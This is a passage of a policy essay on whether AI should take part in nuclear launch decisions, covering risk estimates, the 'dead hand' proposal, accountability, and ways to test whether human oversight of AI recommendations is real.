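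Saltini and Pan instead propose an event tree, a diagram that follows an error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI system produces false evidence of an attack once a year. Backup systems miss one in 1,000 of these errors, officers relay one in 100 of the rest to leaders, and leaders would launch in response to one in 100 of those. The risk of a mistaken launch is then one in 10 million a year. If the officers trust the system so much that they relay half of the errors, the risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 200,000 a year.

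The engineers would need evidence for each of these numbers, and Saltini and Pan concede that the method is weak at measuring human and organizational failures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative goes further and warns that governments may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test AI in nuclear systems. It adds that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

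Human control has never met such a standard either. Barrett and colleagues' average estimate of the risk of a launch because of a false warning is 2% a year, which is 200,000 times the limit that Saltini and Pan suggest. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 200 times the limit. A government that demands near-perfect proof that a machine is reliable, but accepts an untested president, has some reason other than measured reliability. The reason could be principle, or that officials are more comfortable with a risk they have lived with for decades.

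Saltini and Pan argue that the safety outcome "is what matters" and that, without a limit on the risk, promises to keep a human in the loop offer little more than an "illusion of safety". They don't recommend automatic launch, and they accept that even the lowest achievable risk may be unacceptable. But their standard doesn't separately require that a person decide, so an automatic system could in theory meet it.

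### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known argument for an automated American response in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They were more worried about time than accuracy. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order before the command system was destroyed. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system to detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance. An enemy would then know that a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation, and would have less reason to try one.

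The worry about the command system is reasonable, and a Pentagon review had reached a similar conclusion in 1981. But the proposal requires AI to be reliable where there is least evidence that it can be, because the software would have only minutes to judge an unprecedented attack, possibly from a new kind of weapon. If it waited for nuclear explosions before responding, it would have much better evidence of an attack, but much of the need for speed would disappear because American submarines would survive and a commander could order them to fire later.

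There are other ways to protect retaliation from an attack on the president. Winnefeld's delayed order would let a president arrange a strike that goes ahead unless someone cancels it. More command posts and better communications would also help. These options have their own dangers, but none requires a machine that can recognize a nuclear attack.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the proposal that September. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control, which he called the ultimate human decision. His remark is better evidence for the principle explanation than the same remark from someone who distrusted all AI. But he was commenting publicly on a system nobody had built, so rejecting it did not require him to give up anything that worked.

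In *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued that AI could make nuclear crises more stable by improving warning and giving leaders more time to think, but that accountable people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. This requirement differs from Saltini and Pan's approach because a lower error rate would not make a machine accountable.

The argument from accountability is weaker, though, if it means answering for the decision afterward, because the president, the courts and the voters might not survive a nuclear war. It makes more sense as a requirement that the public know beforehand who will decide and have had some say in choosing that person. It also requires the president to understand the choice. A president who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it would be formally accountable for a judgment the machine had made.

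### Signs to watch for

The two explanations predict different responses from governments as AI improves. A mixed outcome is also possible, in which a person still formally makes the decision but a machine supplies almost everything it is based on.

| Outcome | Signs that it is happening | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation spreads to the decision, as the reliability explanation predicts | Officials publish accuracy standards for automatic launch; new pledges make exceptions for proven systems | Governments refuse a proven system that would clearly help them |
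| People keep the decision at a real cost, as the principle explanation predicts | Governments reject a faster or more certain system after it passes its tests, and say that a person must decide | Human control disappears once it becomes costly |
| People decide in form only | Pledges stay in place while time for review shrinks and raw data disappears from displays | Officers and leaders regularly catch errors that testers have planted |

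If reliability is the main reason for human control, the first automatic launch order would more likely be for retaliation than for launch on warning, because the evidence of an attack is strongest after nuclear explosions. It would probably apply only when leaders were dead or out of reach. Officials would at first switch the system on only in a crisis, then leave it on for longer as it built up a good record.

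However, a government whose submarines and commanders would survive an attack would have little use for even a perfect machine. It might never automate, but this would not show that it was acting on principle. A better test is a country with vulnerable forces or leaders and AI that it trusts. Saltini and Pan expect states that feel at a disadvantage to accept more risk from AI in return for speed. If several such states had reliable systems and still refused to automate, the reliability explanation would be hard to defend.

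The United States may face an easier version of this choice in missile defense before anyone faces it in retaliation. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, plans to demonstrate space-based interceptors by 2028 for Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield. The interceptors could hit missiles in the boost phase and other phases of flight. The command writes that missile defenses "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to deal with the speed of the threats. Senior military leaders also see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

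If the interceptors work, the 1987 rule requiring a human decision to fire on missiles in the boost phase could have a real drawback for the first time, because waiting for a person could let missiles through. Congress could then keep the rule and accept that risk, which would support the principle explanation, or repeal it once the software had passed its tests, which would support the reliability explanation. If the rule were quietly reinterpreted so that an officer's decision to switch the system on counted as the human decision, the result would be closer to the mixed outcome. A mistaken interception is much less serious than mistaken nuclear retaliation, so a decision to automate the defense would reveal less about nuclear launch than a decision to keep a person in charge of the defense.

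The principle explanation needs evidence that a government gave something up to keep the decision with people, but the sacrifice may be money rather than military effectiveness. Suppose an automatic system would get a retaliation order through in 99% of attacks, and people using the existing command posts would manage 90%. A government that believed a person must decide might spend billions of dollars on new aircraft and bunkers to raise the second figure to 98%. If it was offered the cheaper machine and had good reason to trust it, that spending would be much better evidence of principle than another pledge.

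If a principle explains why launch decisions stayed with people, we would still need to ask which one. In its questions to Correll, the Senate committee attributed the president's sole authority to the need to preserve civilian control of the military and to respond in time. Correll agreed in one word that the president should have that authority, and gave no reason. Neither of the committee's reasons requires a person to weigh the decision to kill. Civilian control requires only that the forces obey the president, and the need to respond in time could be used to argue for automation.

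Signs of the mixed outcome have already appeared in conventional war. The United States used AI to analyze intelligence and identify targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Agahi cites the February 28 strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the same concern about speed at a September hearing in Washington. The Arms Control Association worries that people could lose oversight of nuclear war plans as well as of the final decision, because AI may help prepare the plans long before a crisis.

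People should rarely overrule a machine that is nearly always right, so the number of times they do so is a poor measure of human control. Testers could instead plant false recommendations in exercises without warning the participants. Officers who rejected 90 of 100 planted errors would be adding a check, while officers who rejected three would mostly be approving whatever the machine recommended. The exercises should also include simulated attacks that the machine identifies correctly, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Governments would probably keep the results secret, but they could show them to legislators or independent reviewers.

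A mixed outcome would fit some versions of the principle explanation better than others. Political command and legal authority might survive, because the president would still give the order. Moral responsibility would survive only if the president had enough time and information to reach a different conclusion from the machine's. The reliability explanation could also account for the mixed outcome as a temporary stage that would end once governments trusted the machine enough to drop the approval step. That explanation would become less convincing if the approval step lasted for decades after it had become a disadvantage.

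How governments use the time AI saves may be the easiest sign to interpret. If software assesses an attack three minutes faster, a government could give those minutes to the president, as Cox and Williams hope. It could instead shorten the launch schedule by three minutes, leaving the president with no more time than before and more dependent on the software.
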